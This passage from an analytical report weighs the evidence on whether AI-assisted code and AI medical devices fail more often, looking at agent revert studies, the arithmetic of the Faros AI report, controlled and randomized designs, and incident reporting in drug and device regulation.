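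Laboratory results are worse. Pearce and colleagues, whom both studies cite, found that about 40% of the programs Copilot wrote for security-sensitive tasks were vulnerable. They chose situations where mistakes were likely, so the figure doesn't apply to everyday work.

A count of confirmed flaws would be better evidence than any of these. A researcher could start with published vulnerabilities, trace each one to the change that introduced it and check whether that change was labeled as AI-assisted. To compare rates, the researcher would still need to know how many changes of each kind were made. The count would also be inflated for whichever kind of code people had searched more thoroughly or for longer.

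Task selection also complicates the comparison of potential breaking changes. These are changes that could stop other software from working with the code, for example by renaming a function that the other software uses. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) found them in 3.45% of agents' patches and 7.40% of human ones. The lower rate could mean that agents are more careful or that they get less redesign work. Developers often make breaking changes on purpose when they redesign a system, and they may prefer to do that work themselves.

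### What the studies jointly support

| Study | Measure | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | revert on the main file within 90 days | 6.1% (Codex) to 14.5% (Devin) | 11.5% |
| Khosravani and Mockus | reverted commits | 0.17% (Aider) to 1.38% (OpenHands) | 0.90% to 1.6% |
| *Who Finishes the Job?* | fix within 30 days | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | bugs traced with SZZ | similar or slightly lower | |
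| *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* | potential breaking change | 2.6% (Codex) to 5.1% (Claude Code) | 7.4% |
| *Debt Behind the AI Boom* | new issue in the code | 7.5% (Copilot) to 14.8% (Gemini) | not measured |

In these public projects, AI-assisted changes do not consistently fail more often than human changes. Some agents do better than people on some measures, and others do worse. *Who Finishes the Job?* provides the clearest evidence that AI-assisted changes fail more often overall, but missing human fixes could explain much of the difference.

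Differences between agents can also be larger than the difference between agents and people. In Kraishan's data, the rates for Codex and Devin are 8.4 percentage points apart, while the rate for all agents together is about 4 points below the human rate. A company that asks only whether "AI" is safe could miss that one of its tools is much worse than another.

The studies don't show which agent is best. Codex has the lowest revert rate in Kraishan's study and the highest rate of later fixes in *Who Finishes the Job?*, at 5.5%. Devin has the most reverts but the fewest new issues per commit in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*. Some of these differences probably reflect the projects and tasks each agent was given.

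Several of these studies are also not fully independent, because Kraishan, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, *Who Finishes the Job?* and both papers by Rahman and colleagues all start from AIDev. The pull requests in AIDev date from before August 2025, and the agents that wrote them now run on much more capable models. People also give agents harder work now, so the failure rate could have risen or fallen. Popular open-source projects may also review changes differently from companies working on private code.

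Finally, most of these comparisons are too small to rule out the kind of rise that is hardest to notice. Kraishan found no significant difference in the odds of a revert between human changes and those from Copilot, Cursor or Claude Code, but the 95% interval for each tool includes odds 25% higher.

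## Comparing teams before and after they adopt AI

AI can cause failures even in code changes made without it, for example by leaving reviewers less time for each change. Comparing a whole team before and after it adopts AI captures these effects, but also the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime. The most striking figure from this kind of comparison, a 243% rise in incidents per pull request, is inconsistent with other numbers in the same report, which suggest a rise closer to 36%. Studies with a control group are more reliable, but the main ones have counted warnings about code rather than failures. Randomized trials would be better still, but many developers now refuse to work without AI, so the most practical experiments compare different ways of using it.

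### What labels miss

Suppose a team releases 500 changes a week, and 4% of them fail. After adopting AI, it releases 500 human changes and 500 AI-assisted ones a week with the same reviewers. The reviewers have half as much time for each change and miss more mistakes, so 6% of both kinds fail. Comparing the team before and after adoption shows that the failure rate rose by half and that failures tripled, from 20 a week to 60. Comparing AI-assisted changes with human ones after adoption would miss this increase, because both kinds fail at the same rate.

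Something like this may be happening at Meta. According to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026), the number of changes per developer rose by 51% in a year and the typical change roughly doubled in length, mostly because of AI agents. Reviewers got to a smaller share of the changes in time.

Labels also don't capture the effect of larger releases. If a release contains 20 changes, each with a 1% chance of breaking it, about 18% of releases will fail. With 40 changes, about 33% will fail, even though each change is as reliable as before. Rolling back a failed release also removes its good changes, whoever wrote them.

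### What else changes over time

A before-and-after comparison is weak evidence because it attributes every change in the failure rate over the period to AI. A company may also have laid off experienced engineers, as Amazon did, or launched a new product whose code fails more often because it is new. Teams may also adopt AI after an unusually bad quarter, after which their failure rate would probably have fallen anyway.

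Better reporting can also look like worse quality, as in hospitals. If staff used to log 60% of incidents and software now automatically logs 95%, recorded incidents will rise by 58% even if the actual number stays the same. Companies that invest in AI may well automate their incident logging at about the same time.

If teams adopted AI in different months and each team's failure rate rose soon after its own adoption, a company-wide change, such as a new logging system, is less likely to explain the rise.

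### The Faros AI report

Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) uses two years of telemetry from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. For each team, it compares the two quarters when the fewest developers used AI with the two quarters when the most did. Some of the results are:

| Measure | Change from low to high AI use |
|---|---|
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% |
| Incidents per month | +57.9% |
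| Merged pull requests per developer | +16.2% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51.3% |
| Median time in review | +441.5% |

Faros AI concludes that the probability of an incident per merged pull request "has more than tripled". *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, repeats the finding that incidents per pull request grew several times faster than output.

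The incident figures can't all describe one fixed group of teams. If monthly incidents are 1.579 times as high as before and incidents per pull request are 3.427 times as high, the number of pull requests must be

1.579 / 3.427 ≈ 0.46

times what it was, a fall of 54%. But pull requests per developer rose by 16.2%. Both could be true only if the teams had lost about 60% of their developers, which nothing in the report suggests.

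One possible explanation is that Faros AI averaged the percentage changes of individual teams. Here is how that could happen with four teams that start out identical:

| | Pull requests a month | Incidents a month | Incidents per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams A, B and C, each | 100 → 150 (+50%) | 10 → 18 (+80%) | 0.10 → 0.12 (+20%) |
| Team D | 100 → 10 (−90%) | 10 → 10 (0%) | 0.10 → 1.00 (+900%) |
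| Average of the four percentages | +15% | +60% | +240% |
| All four teams added together | 400 → 460 (+15%) | 40 → 64 (+60%) | 0.10 → 0.14 (+39%) |

Team D has nearly finished its project, so it merges few changes, but the software it has already released keeps failing. Its number of incidents hasn't changed, yet its ratio of incidents to merged changes rises tenfold and dominates the average. The averages are close to the three figures Faros AI reports, but the combined rate rises by only 39%.

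Faros AI excluded outliers, so its data may not include a team as extreme as D, but many milder cases would have a similar effect. Different figures may also come from different sets of companies, because not every company records every measure. Faros AI included a measure if at least six companies had data on it.

If team sizes stayed the same, a 57.9% rise in incidents and a 16.2% rise in pull requests would mean about 36% more incidents per pull request (1.579 / 1.162 ≈ 1.36). That increase would still be serious if AI caused it.

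The bug figures are more consistent. They imply that pull requests per developer rose by about 20% (1.54 / 1.287), close to the reported 16.2%, so the 28.7% increase in bugs per pull request is more believable than the tripling of incidents. Pull requests also became 51% larger, so bugs per changed line may have fallen. Faros AI plans to check in a later edition whether larger pull requests explain most of the deterioration.

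None of this shows how much of the rise AI caused. AI use grew at most companies over the two years, so the quarters with the least use probably came early and those with the most came late. The large number of teams doesn't help much, because teams at the same company often use the same incident system and go through the same layoffs. If one big company automated its logging, hundreds of teams could appear to get worse at once. Faros AI also reported only measures with a statistically significant link to AI use, which tends to exaggerate the reported effects.

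Comparison with the company's 2025 report is another reason for caution. In that report, merged pull requests per developer were up 98% and bugs per developer were up 9%. Faros AI says the two reports cover different groups and that comparisons show only the direction of change, but it still calls the increase from 9% to 54% "a concerning acceleration". The different mix of customers could explain much of that increase.

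Faros AI sells software that tracks engineering work and controls how AI agents take part in it, so it benefits if managers worry about the quality of AI-written code. That is a reason to check its arithmetic, but the data is still useful because few outsiders can see incident records from so many private companies.

### Surveys and other industry data

DORA, a research program at Google Cloud, surveys software professionals about how they work. Google sells AI coding tools, so DORA has less obvious reason than Faros AI to look for problems with them. In 2024, DORA estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2% increase in "delivery instability" and a 1.5% decrease in throughput. Delivery instability combines the change failure rate with the share of releases that were unplanned repairs after an incident.

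DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), based on nearly 5,000 responses, again found more instability among people who used AI more, but this time it also found higher throughput. It isn't clear whether the link with instability became stronger or weaker. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the 2025 effects are in standard deviations, so they can't be compared directly with the earlier percentages.

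DORA's survey compares people who answered in the same few weeks, adjusting for differences in their traits and working environment, and doesn't follow teams over time. Someone on a team with constant outages may turn to AI to keep up with the repairs, in which case instability would lead to AI use rather than the reverse. DORA's measure of adoption also includes people's trust in AI as well as their use of it.

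People who used AI more also reported better code quality. They may be misjudging their code, or the code in each change may be better while the team releases so much of it that reviews and tests can't keep up.

DX sells a platform for measuring the work of software teams and analyzes data from more than 500 customers. Reock's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (July 2026) reported that change failure rates had become more volatile. Some companies' rates had moved by about 3 percentage points, against an industry benchmark of 4%. The previous quarter's report had found increases of nearly 2 points. Reock thinks AI amplified existing swings.

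Chance could produce such a swing at a small company. If a company makes 200 releases a quarter and its true failure rate stays at 4%, its measured rates in two quarters will differ by at least 3 points about one time in six. With 5,000 releases a quarter, this would practically never happen. How to interpret the wider spread therefore depends on how large the companies at the extremes are.

If the spread is real, some companies are getting much worse while others improve, and an average could hide this. Such a spread would fit DORA's view that AI magnifies the strengths and weaknesses an organization already has. But in Faros AI's data, quality fell just as much at companies with strong engineering practices as at others. DX and Faros AI also report different trends in release frequency. Releases became more frequent in most parts of DX's data, but weekly releases fell by about 11% at the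 roughly one-tenth of Faros AI's teams that track them.

CircleCI sells a service that automatically builds and tests code. The success rate of builds on its platform fell to a five-year low but had recovered by August 2026. Researchers who ended a study at the low point could have blamed AI for a lasting decline, but they would have found a much smaller decline if they had continued until August. Most failed builds are near misses, so an increase could mean either more mistakes or better tests.

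### Difference-in-differences

A control group can separate AI's effect from changes that would have happened anyway. Suppose a company measures failure rates in two groups of teams over the same two years:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that adopted AI | 4.0% | 5.5% | +1.5 points |
| Teams that did not | 3.5% | 4.5% | +1.0 point |

The rate also rose in teams without AI, perhaps because the company began logging incidents more thoroughly. If the same thing happened in the teams that adopted AI, it accounts for 1 point of their increase, which leaves 0.5 points for AI:

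(5.5 − 4.0) − (4.5 − 3.5) = 0.5

Difference-in-differences compares the change in failure rate among teams that adopt AI with the change among teams that don't. The groups can start with different failure rates, but the method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without AI their rates would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can't observe what would have happened to the adopting teams without AI. They can only check whether the two groups' rates changed by similar amounts before adoption, which would make the assumption more plausible but wouldn't prove it.

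The estimate also depends on whether better logging raises every team's rate by the same number of points or by the same proportion. If the proportion is the same, the adopting teams would have reached 4.0 × 4.5/3.5, or about 5.1%, without AI, and AI's effect would be about 0.4 points. The method also can't correct for other changes that affected only the adopting teams. If the company bought AI tools for the same teams where it laid off testers, the estimate of AI's effect would include the effect of the layoffs.

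The comparison is also less precise, because each of the four rates varies by chance. To detect the same difference, a company needs about four times as many changes in total as it would to compare just two groups.

Teams usually adopt AI at different times. That helps, because those that adopt late can serve as controls for those that adopt early. But the reverse comparison can mislead. If a team adopted AI in January and its failure rate is still climbing in June, using it as a control for a team that adopts in June will make AI's effect on the second team look too small. Newer methods avoid this in four steps:

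1. Take only data unaffected by the tool, from teams that never adopted it and from the others before they did.
2. Estimate each team's usual level and how much the level shifted in each month across all teams.
3. Use these to predict what each adopting team's results would have been without the tool.
4. Subtract the predictions from the actual results and average the differences.

### Cursor and coding agents in public projects

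He, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, used this method on 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. They dated adoption by the first commit of a Cursor configuration file. They compared these projects with 1,380 others that had no such file but used the same programming languages and had similar activity over the previous six months.

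In the first month after adoption, programmers added three to five times as many lines of code as expected, but this gain disappeared after two months. On average, static-analysis warnings stayed 30% higher than they would have been without Cursor, and code complexity stayed 42% higher. The complexity score measures how hard code is to follow, for example because it has many nested conditions.

The projects and their controls had followed similar trends before adoption, as the method requires. The effects were also larger in projects where Cursor users made most of the commits, as one would expect if Cursor was the cause. Some of the control projects probably used other AI tools, so the study measures the effect of adopting Cursor rather than of using AI compared with using none.

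But most warnings, like most of the issues counted in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, never lead to an outage, and many failures produce no warning. For example, if a programmer misunderstands when a customer should get a refund, the code can trigger no warnings and still pay out the wrong amount.

The 30% is also a rise in each project's total warnings, and bigger projects have more code that can trigger them. In a second analysis, which modeled how code size and quality affect each other over time, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by about 9%. He and colleagues conclude that much of the rise in warnings came from the growth of the code. As with the size of a change, though, adjusting for project size removes part of AI's effect if AI is the reason the project grew. The total is more relevant to the people who maintain the code, while the adjusted figure is more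 useful for judging how well AI writes it.

Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, repeated the analysis for projects that adopted coding agents:

| | No earlier sign of AI editors | Already used AI editors |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 401 | 117 |
| Commits | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Static-analysis warnings | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Code complexity | +35% | +43% |

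Teams that already used AI editors got little extra speed from agents, but their code still became more complex. This result is less certain than the one for Cursor, because complexity was already unusually high two months before the first pull request by an agent. These teams may have started using agents earlier without leaving a trace, or they may have been in the middle of a big project that would have made the code more complex anyway. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge the problem.

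*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) then divided the same projects by whether they kept instructions for AI tools alongside their code. Among projects with no earlier AI editor, complexity rose by 53% in those without instructions and 27% in those with them. Writing instructions may help, but teams that write them are probably more careful in other ways too. The researchers call their findings "hypothesis-generating", which seems right. A company could test the idea by adding instructions to a random half of its projects.

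A different control group avoids part of this problem. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) compared projects in programming languages that GitHub Copilot officially supported at launch with projects in other languages. The projects hadn't chosen their language with Copilot in mind, so the comparison doesn't depend on which teams were keen on AI. After the launch, projects in supported languages added about 18% more lines of code, and their pull requests needed more rework. Rework is a closer measure of near misses than warnings are. But something else could have affected the supported languages at the same time, and many programmers using those languages never used Copilot.

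### When AI changes the denominator

Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, compared 74 Java projects that adopted AI agents with 77 that did not. They looked for problems in how the parts of a program fit together, such as two parts that each depend on the other. In the projects that adopted agents, the number of these problems hardly changed (+1.1%, well within chance), but the amount of code grew by 12.8%. The number of problems per thousand lines fell by 6.7% because there was more code, not because there were fewer problems.

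A failure rate can mislead in the same way when AI splits work into smaller changes. A company should therefore analyze the number of failures and the number of changes separately, as well as their ratio. Doing so would also have exposed the contradiction in Faros AI's figures.

The two parts of a ratio have to measure comparable things. Larsen and Moghaddam note that warnings in the Cursor study rose by 30% and lines of code by 28.6%, and infer that warnings per line went up. But the 28.6% is the rise in lines added each month, while the 30% is the rise in all the warnings in a project. A project of 100,000 lines that used to add 1,000 lines a month and now adds 1,286 has not grown by 28.6%. The two percentages therefore don't show whether warnings per line rose or fell.

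### Randomized trials

Choosing at random who uses AI removes most of these difficulties, but the largest trials so far have measured output. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) describes three field experiments by Cui and colleagues with 4,867 developers, in which access to an AI assistant increased the number of completed tasks by 26%. In principle, an experiment of that size could have detected a rise in the failure rate from 4% to 5% within a few weeks, if the companies had traced failures to individual changes.

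In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI-assisted code is harder for other people to maintain. The experiment had 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, new participants each extended a randomly assigned solution from the first phase, without using AI. Those given AI-assisted code took about as long as the others and wrote code of similar quality.

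This is mildly reassuring. The random draw made the two groups in the second phase comparable, but Borg and colleagues treat the first phase as observational, so the developers who used AI may have differed in other ways from those who didn't. The experiment also took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common, and it didn't measure failures in live systems.

Borg and colleagues also describe an experiment at ANZ Bank in which about 100 people solved programming exercises with and without Copilot. The code written with Copilot had fewer bugs. This result is weak evidence about outages, because short exercises leave out most of what makes real changes risky, such as old code that nobody fully understands. The experiment does show that a trial can measure bugs as well as speed.

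### METR and the disappearing control group

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in early 2025 in which experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do. METR then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) now considers the results unreliable because the developers and tasks were no longer representative. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, and 4% less for the newcomers, but the interval around each estimate includes zero. METR collected plenty of data, although The Next Web's *Developers won’t work without AI anymore* reported that it couldn't repeat its study.

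Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Pay had also dropped from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. METR thinks the trial underestimated how much AI speeds people up, because it missed the tasks where AI helps most.

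METR measured time, but a trial that counted failures would have the same problem. Some participants were also less likely to finish a task if it was assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Suppose AI has no effect on failures, and each group gets 80 easy tasks with a 2% failure rate and 20 hard ones with a 10% failure rate. If both groups finish every task, both have a failure rate of 3.6%. If the group without AI gives up on half of its hard tasks, the failure rate among its finished tasks falls to 2.9%, and AI appears to raise the failure rate by a quarter. Researchers should therefore report unfinished tasks alongside failures.

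METR is considering several other designs. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to take part. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop them from choosing easy ones, though such tasks are less realistic. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join.

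DX also has few non-users left to serve as a control group. Reock writes that more than 90% of developers at DX's customers now use AI, so comparing users with non-users "tells us very little now". AI wrote 24% of the code at these companies in late 2025 and 52% in the second quarter of 2026.

### Staggered rollouts

A company can still run a fair trial when it introduces a new tool if it randomizes the order in which teams receive it. Suppose it has 40 teams and randomly picks 10 more each month to receive a new coding agent. It can compare 10 teams that have the agent with 30 that don't in the first month, 20 with 20 in the second, and 30 with 10 in the third. By the fourth month, every team has the agent. Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial. Nobody has to give up a tool they already use, and most companies already introduce new tools gradually.

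The company should randomly select whole teams, rather than individual developers, to get the agent first. If half the developers on a team had the agent and produced twice as many changes, the reviewers would have less time for everyone's work. Failures would rise in both halves of the team, so comparing them would miss the effect. The company also has to trace later failures back to changes made during the first three months, because many bugs surface only after every team has the agent.

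Failure rates differ between teams, so the precision of the comparison depends on the number of teams as well as the number of changes. If true failure rates typically vary by about 2 percentage points between teams, 20,000 changes from 40 teams provide only about as much information as 3,200 independent changes. Comparing each team with its own earlier failure rate recovers much of the lost information.

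### Experiments when everyone uses AI

Even if everyone works with AI, a company can randomize how they use it. The model is the easiest thing to randomize. When a new version comes out, the company can randomly send half of all tasks to it and half to the old version for a few weeks. Developers have little reason to avoid the trial, since they get AI either way and may not know which version they have.

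Such a trial shows whether the new model causes more failures than the old one, but not whether either causes more than people working alone. A chain of comparisons can give a rough answer. Suppose that a company once measured 25% more failures with its first model than without AI. Later trials find that the second model causes 10% fewer failures than the first, and the third 5% fewer than the second. Relative to work without AI, the third model's failure rate is then about

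1.25 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 1.07

or 7% higher. Every link adds its own error, and the chain assumes that the ratios would be the same for today's tasks as for the ones in each trial. That becomes less believable as people give AI harder work. It also can't begin unless someone measured the first ratio while some people still worked without AI.

A company can randomize an agent's level of autonomy in the same way. For half of the tasks, it could require the agent to show a programmer its plan before editing anything, and for the other half, it could let the agent start immediately. If the failure rate is the same in both groups, the extra step is probably not worth the delay. The company should leave out tasks where acting without approval could do serious damage, but then the result won't apply to those tasks.

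Giving a random sample of changes a second review may be the most useful experiment, because it also measures faults that nobody has reported. Suppose a company releases 10,000 changes a quarter and picks 1,000 at random for a second review after they have passed the first. The second reviewers find faults in 30 of them. About 270 of the other 9,000 changes, give or take 95, then probably have similar faults, not counting any that the second reviewers would also have missed. If the company repeats this every quarter with the same standards, it can see whether more faults are getting past the first reviewers as AI increases their workload.

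The company can also compare what happens after release. If 4.0% of the changes with one review fail and only 2.5% of those with two, the second review prevents more than a third of failures. This comparison is reliable only if the changes that get a second review are chosen at random. Meta, for example, now uses an automated system to review some changes that it already considers low-risk. These changes are reverted a third as often as others and cause production incidents a fiftieth as often, but they should fail less often whoever reviews them. To find out how good the automated review is, Meta could send a random tenth of them to human reviewers instead and compare the two groups.

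## Pooling reports across organizations

A flaw in a widely used AI model may cause thousands of odd failures in total but only one or two at each company, where nobody would notice them. Drug regulators have long searched pooled reports for such patterns, even though they don't know how many people took each drug. Applied to AI, their method can pick out an error that is unusually common among the reports about one tool, but it can't detect a tool that makes every kind of failure more common. US reports on AI medical devices have the same limits. The main AI laws require reports only of serious incidents, whereas the EU's rules for medical devices also require manufacturers to report certain rises in minor ones.

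### What a total can show

Suppose a new version of a popular model mishandles time zones in one kind of calculation. A typical company that uses the model had 2 time-zone bugs a month and now has 3. Even with the old version, it would have had 3 or more in about one month in three, so it has no reason to investigate. But across 1,000 such companies, the monthly total rises from 2,000 to 3,000. If the bugs are independent, chance would rarely move that total by more than about 90.

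If only 100 of the 1,000 companies use the model, the total rises to 2,100, which is 2.2 standard deviations above normal and easy to dismiss. An analyst who knows which 100 companies use it can count their bugs separately and see a rise from 200 to 300, or 7 standard deviations. Pooled reports are therefore far more useful if they name the model.

Pooling doesn't remove influences that affect every company at once. For example, time-zone bugs probably rise at every company in the week the clocks change in spring. Comparing companies that use the model with similar companies that don't corrects for these shared influences. Companies also count failures differently, so the total can jump when a company with a broader definition of failure joins. The analyst can avoid this by following a fixed set of companies.

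### Finding signals without a denominator

A drug regulator receives reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and drug companies. It usually doesn't know how many people took the drug without trouble, so it can't calculate a rate. It can still ask whether one side effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a drug. This is called disproportionality analysis, and the same calculation works for AI tools:

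| | Reports of wrong dates | Other reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI tool | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| All other tools | 100 | 4,900 | 5,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio divides the first share by the second:

(30 / 200) / (100 / 5,000) = 15% / 2% = 7.5

If wrong dates made up the usual 2% of reports about this tool, there would be about 4 such reports instead of 30. The reporting odds ratio, a similar measure, uses odds instead of shares and gives (30 × 4,900) / (170 × 100), or about 8.6.

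A high ratio is weak evidence when it rests on only a few reports. A tool with 3 wrong dates among 20 reports also scores 7.5, but chance alone would produce 3 or more about once in 125 tries, and a regulator checks thousands of combinations. Analysts therefore often set a minimum number of reports, such as the three required in *Neurological Adverse Events Associated with the Use of Janus Kinase Inhibitors*. Bayesian versions of the method also pull ratios based on few reports toward 1. One simple way is to add half a report to both the actual and the expected number. The ratio for the tool with 30 wrong dates then falls only to 6.8 (30.5/4.5), while the ratio for the tool with 3 falls to 3.9 (3.5/0.9).

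### Why the ratio is not a rate

*Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* explains that a spontaneous reporting system can't provide a true estimate of risk because it has no data on people who took a drug and had no problem. Similarly, a tool with a ratio of 7.5 may even get dates wrong less often than the other tools. If its 200 reports came from 2 million tasks and the other tools' 5,000 came from 5 million, it got dates wrong in 15 tasks per million and the others in 20. Its ratio is high because it rarely fails in other ways.

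More worryingly, disproportionality analysis will miss an even rise in ordinary failures, however large, though it can find a distinctive flaw. If a tool makes every kind of failure twice as common, each kind still makes up the same share of the tool's reports, so all its ratios are 1.

People's reasons for reporting also affect the ratio. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* describes notoriety bias, in which media attention or an official warning prompts more reports. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* adds lawsuits to the list, and notes that a patient, a doctor and the manufacturer may each report the same event. In the next table the tool is equally reliable in every row:

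| What happens to the reports | Share for this tool | Share for other tools | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% | 2% | 7.5 |
| News about wrong dates brings 40 more reports of them | 29% | 2% | 14.6 |
| News about another fault brings 200 reports of that fault | 7.5% | 2% | 3.8 |
| Users get used to wrong dates and report only a third as many | 5.6% | 2% | 2.8 |
| An analyst finds that 15 of the 30 reports are duplicates | 8.1% | 2% | 4.1 |
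| Half of the other tools' reports concern tools with the same flaw | 15% | 8.5% | 1.8 |

The problem in the last row particularly affects AI because many products run on the same few models. An analyst who compares products may largely be comparing a model with itself. Grouping the reports by model would avoid this, but only if people know which model each product uses.

A high ratio is therefore a reason to investigate, for example by reading the reports, removing duplicates and looking for data on how many people use the tool. But *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* concludes that the vast majority of published signals of this kind have never been verified. An unverified signal may still be real, but a pharmacist who reads about one has no way to tell whether it is.

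### AI medical devices

The largest public collection of reports on AI products is probably MAUDE, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database of medical device reports. Manufacturers have to report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. Doctors and patients can also submit reports voluntarily.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports linked to a set of 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023. About 91% described malfunctions. Two kinds of device accounted for 594 of the reports (63%). One identifies microbes from a patient's sample, and the other is a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app.

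Babic and colleagues also write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports. This seems inconsistent with their own breakdown, in which the four largest of 20 product categories contain only 82%. Reports are still very concentrated, but the devices with the most reports aren't necessarily the most dangerous. They may have more users or manufacturers that report more conscientiously.

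Individual reports can be misleading too. Both deaths in the data involved users of the glucose meter, but nothing in the reports indicated that the meter was responsible. Some of the meter's "malfunctions" were user errors, such as using expired test strips. A remote patient-monitoring platform had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the right people. Every report in the data lacked the location of the event, and about a third lacked its date, which is needed to tell whether a failure happened before or after a software update.

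Some failures can't be captured in a report of a single incident. If a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, it hasn't necessarily made a mistake. If it gives the same estimate to 100 patients and only 30 are ill, something is wrong, but no single case shows it. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates on how their devices perform and where people use them.

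Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, an investigation published in February 2026, compares reports about one device before and after its manufacturer added AI. The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In the device's first three years or so, without AI, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Between 2021, when the manufacturer added AI, and November 2025, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least 10 people were injured. In most of these injuries, the system allegedly showed the wrong position for an instrument.

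That is roughly a ninefold rise in reports per year. The article doesn't give the number of operations surgeons did with the device, so it is unclear whether the failure rate rose. If operations also grew ninefold, the rate stayed the same. Two patients who had strokes sued, and lawsuits can prompt further reports. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, replied that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that there is "no credible evidence" of a causal link.

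Integra is right that the reports don't prove a connection, but they are a good reason to look for one. The company could publish the number of operations by month and software version. An outside analyst could calculate what share of TruDi's reports mention wrong positions and compare it with the share for navigation systems without AI. A comparison with TruDi's earlier reports would be much weaker because there were only eight.

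Reuters also counted at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. At least 115 of them (8%) mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. That count could overstate AI failures, because most software isn't AI, or understate them, because people usually describe what they saw rather than what caused it. In openFDA data for June to October 2026, which covers all medical devices, 250,506 reports carry the code for incorrect or imprecise readings, and only 10,231 carry the code for a computer software problem. An AI error that produced a wrong reading could easily be among the 250,506.

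Researchers also get different totals depending on how they match reports to devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found 489 reports about 36 devices, while Babic and colleagues found 943 reports for a largely overlapping period. Comparing totals from different studies therefore can't show a trend.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that only 52 of 903 AI devices had any reports in MAUDE. The other 851 may be reliable, but some may have few users, or users who don't report. Manufacturers had recalled 27% of the devices with reports and 3% of those without, which suggests that the reports contain information about safety. However, the study appears to have counted all reports up to August 2024, including any filed after a recall, so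 it doesn't show that the reports gave advance warning.

According to *From model failure to system harm* (2026), only 4% of 266 reports on devices that use machine learning described near misses, while 16% described actual harm. Near misses are surely more common than harm in practice, so the reports are a poor measure of how often people catch a device's mistakes.

### Databases built from the news

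For AI outside medicine, the best-known public collections are the AI Incident Database, which lists Amazon's Kiro outage, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. Both rely mainly on news stories and group articles about the same event into one entry, which removes many duplicates. They are good for learning what can go wrong.

Incident databases compiled from news reports are much less useful for measuring trends, because a failure has to interest a journalist before it can become an entry. Journalists will report on an AI agent that deletes a company's database, but not on one that gives a customer the wrong delivery date. As with staff reports in hospitals, the number of entries can also change while the number of failures stays the same, for example because journalists become more interested in AI or because a kind of failure becomes too common to surprise anyone.

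The databases also don't record how much people use AI, so more entries may only mean that people use it more. A count of entries might still help to detect a large rise in severe failures that nearly always make the news, such as deaths, but it is almost useless for detecting a rise in small, ordinary ones.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the EU wants its incident reports to be compatible with the OECD's monitor. Official reports would be a better source than news, but their usefulness depends on which failures the law covers.

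### Who has to report what

Article 88 of the EU's medical device law, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects. It has applied since May 2021. The requirement covers only increases that could significantly affect the analysis of the device's benefits and risks, and only if the resulting risks are, or threaten to become, unacceptable compared with the benefits.

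*Questions and Answers on Trend Reporting* (2025), a draft from the Medical Device Coordination Group, gives examples such as more frequent skin rashes from adhesive patches. In another example, a laboratory analyzer gives wrong cholesterol results because a chemical foams and the analyzer increasingly dispenses too little of it. No single rash or cholesterol result would need an urgent report. The draft tells manufacturers to pool events from around the world, because one country may have too few to show a significant rise.

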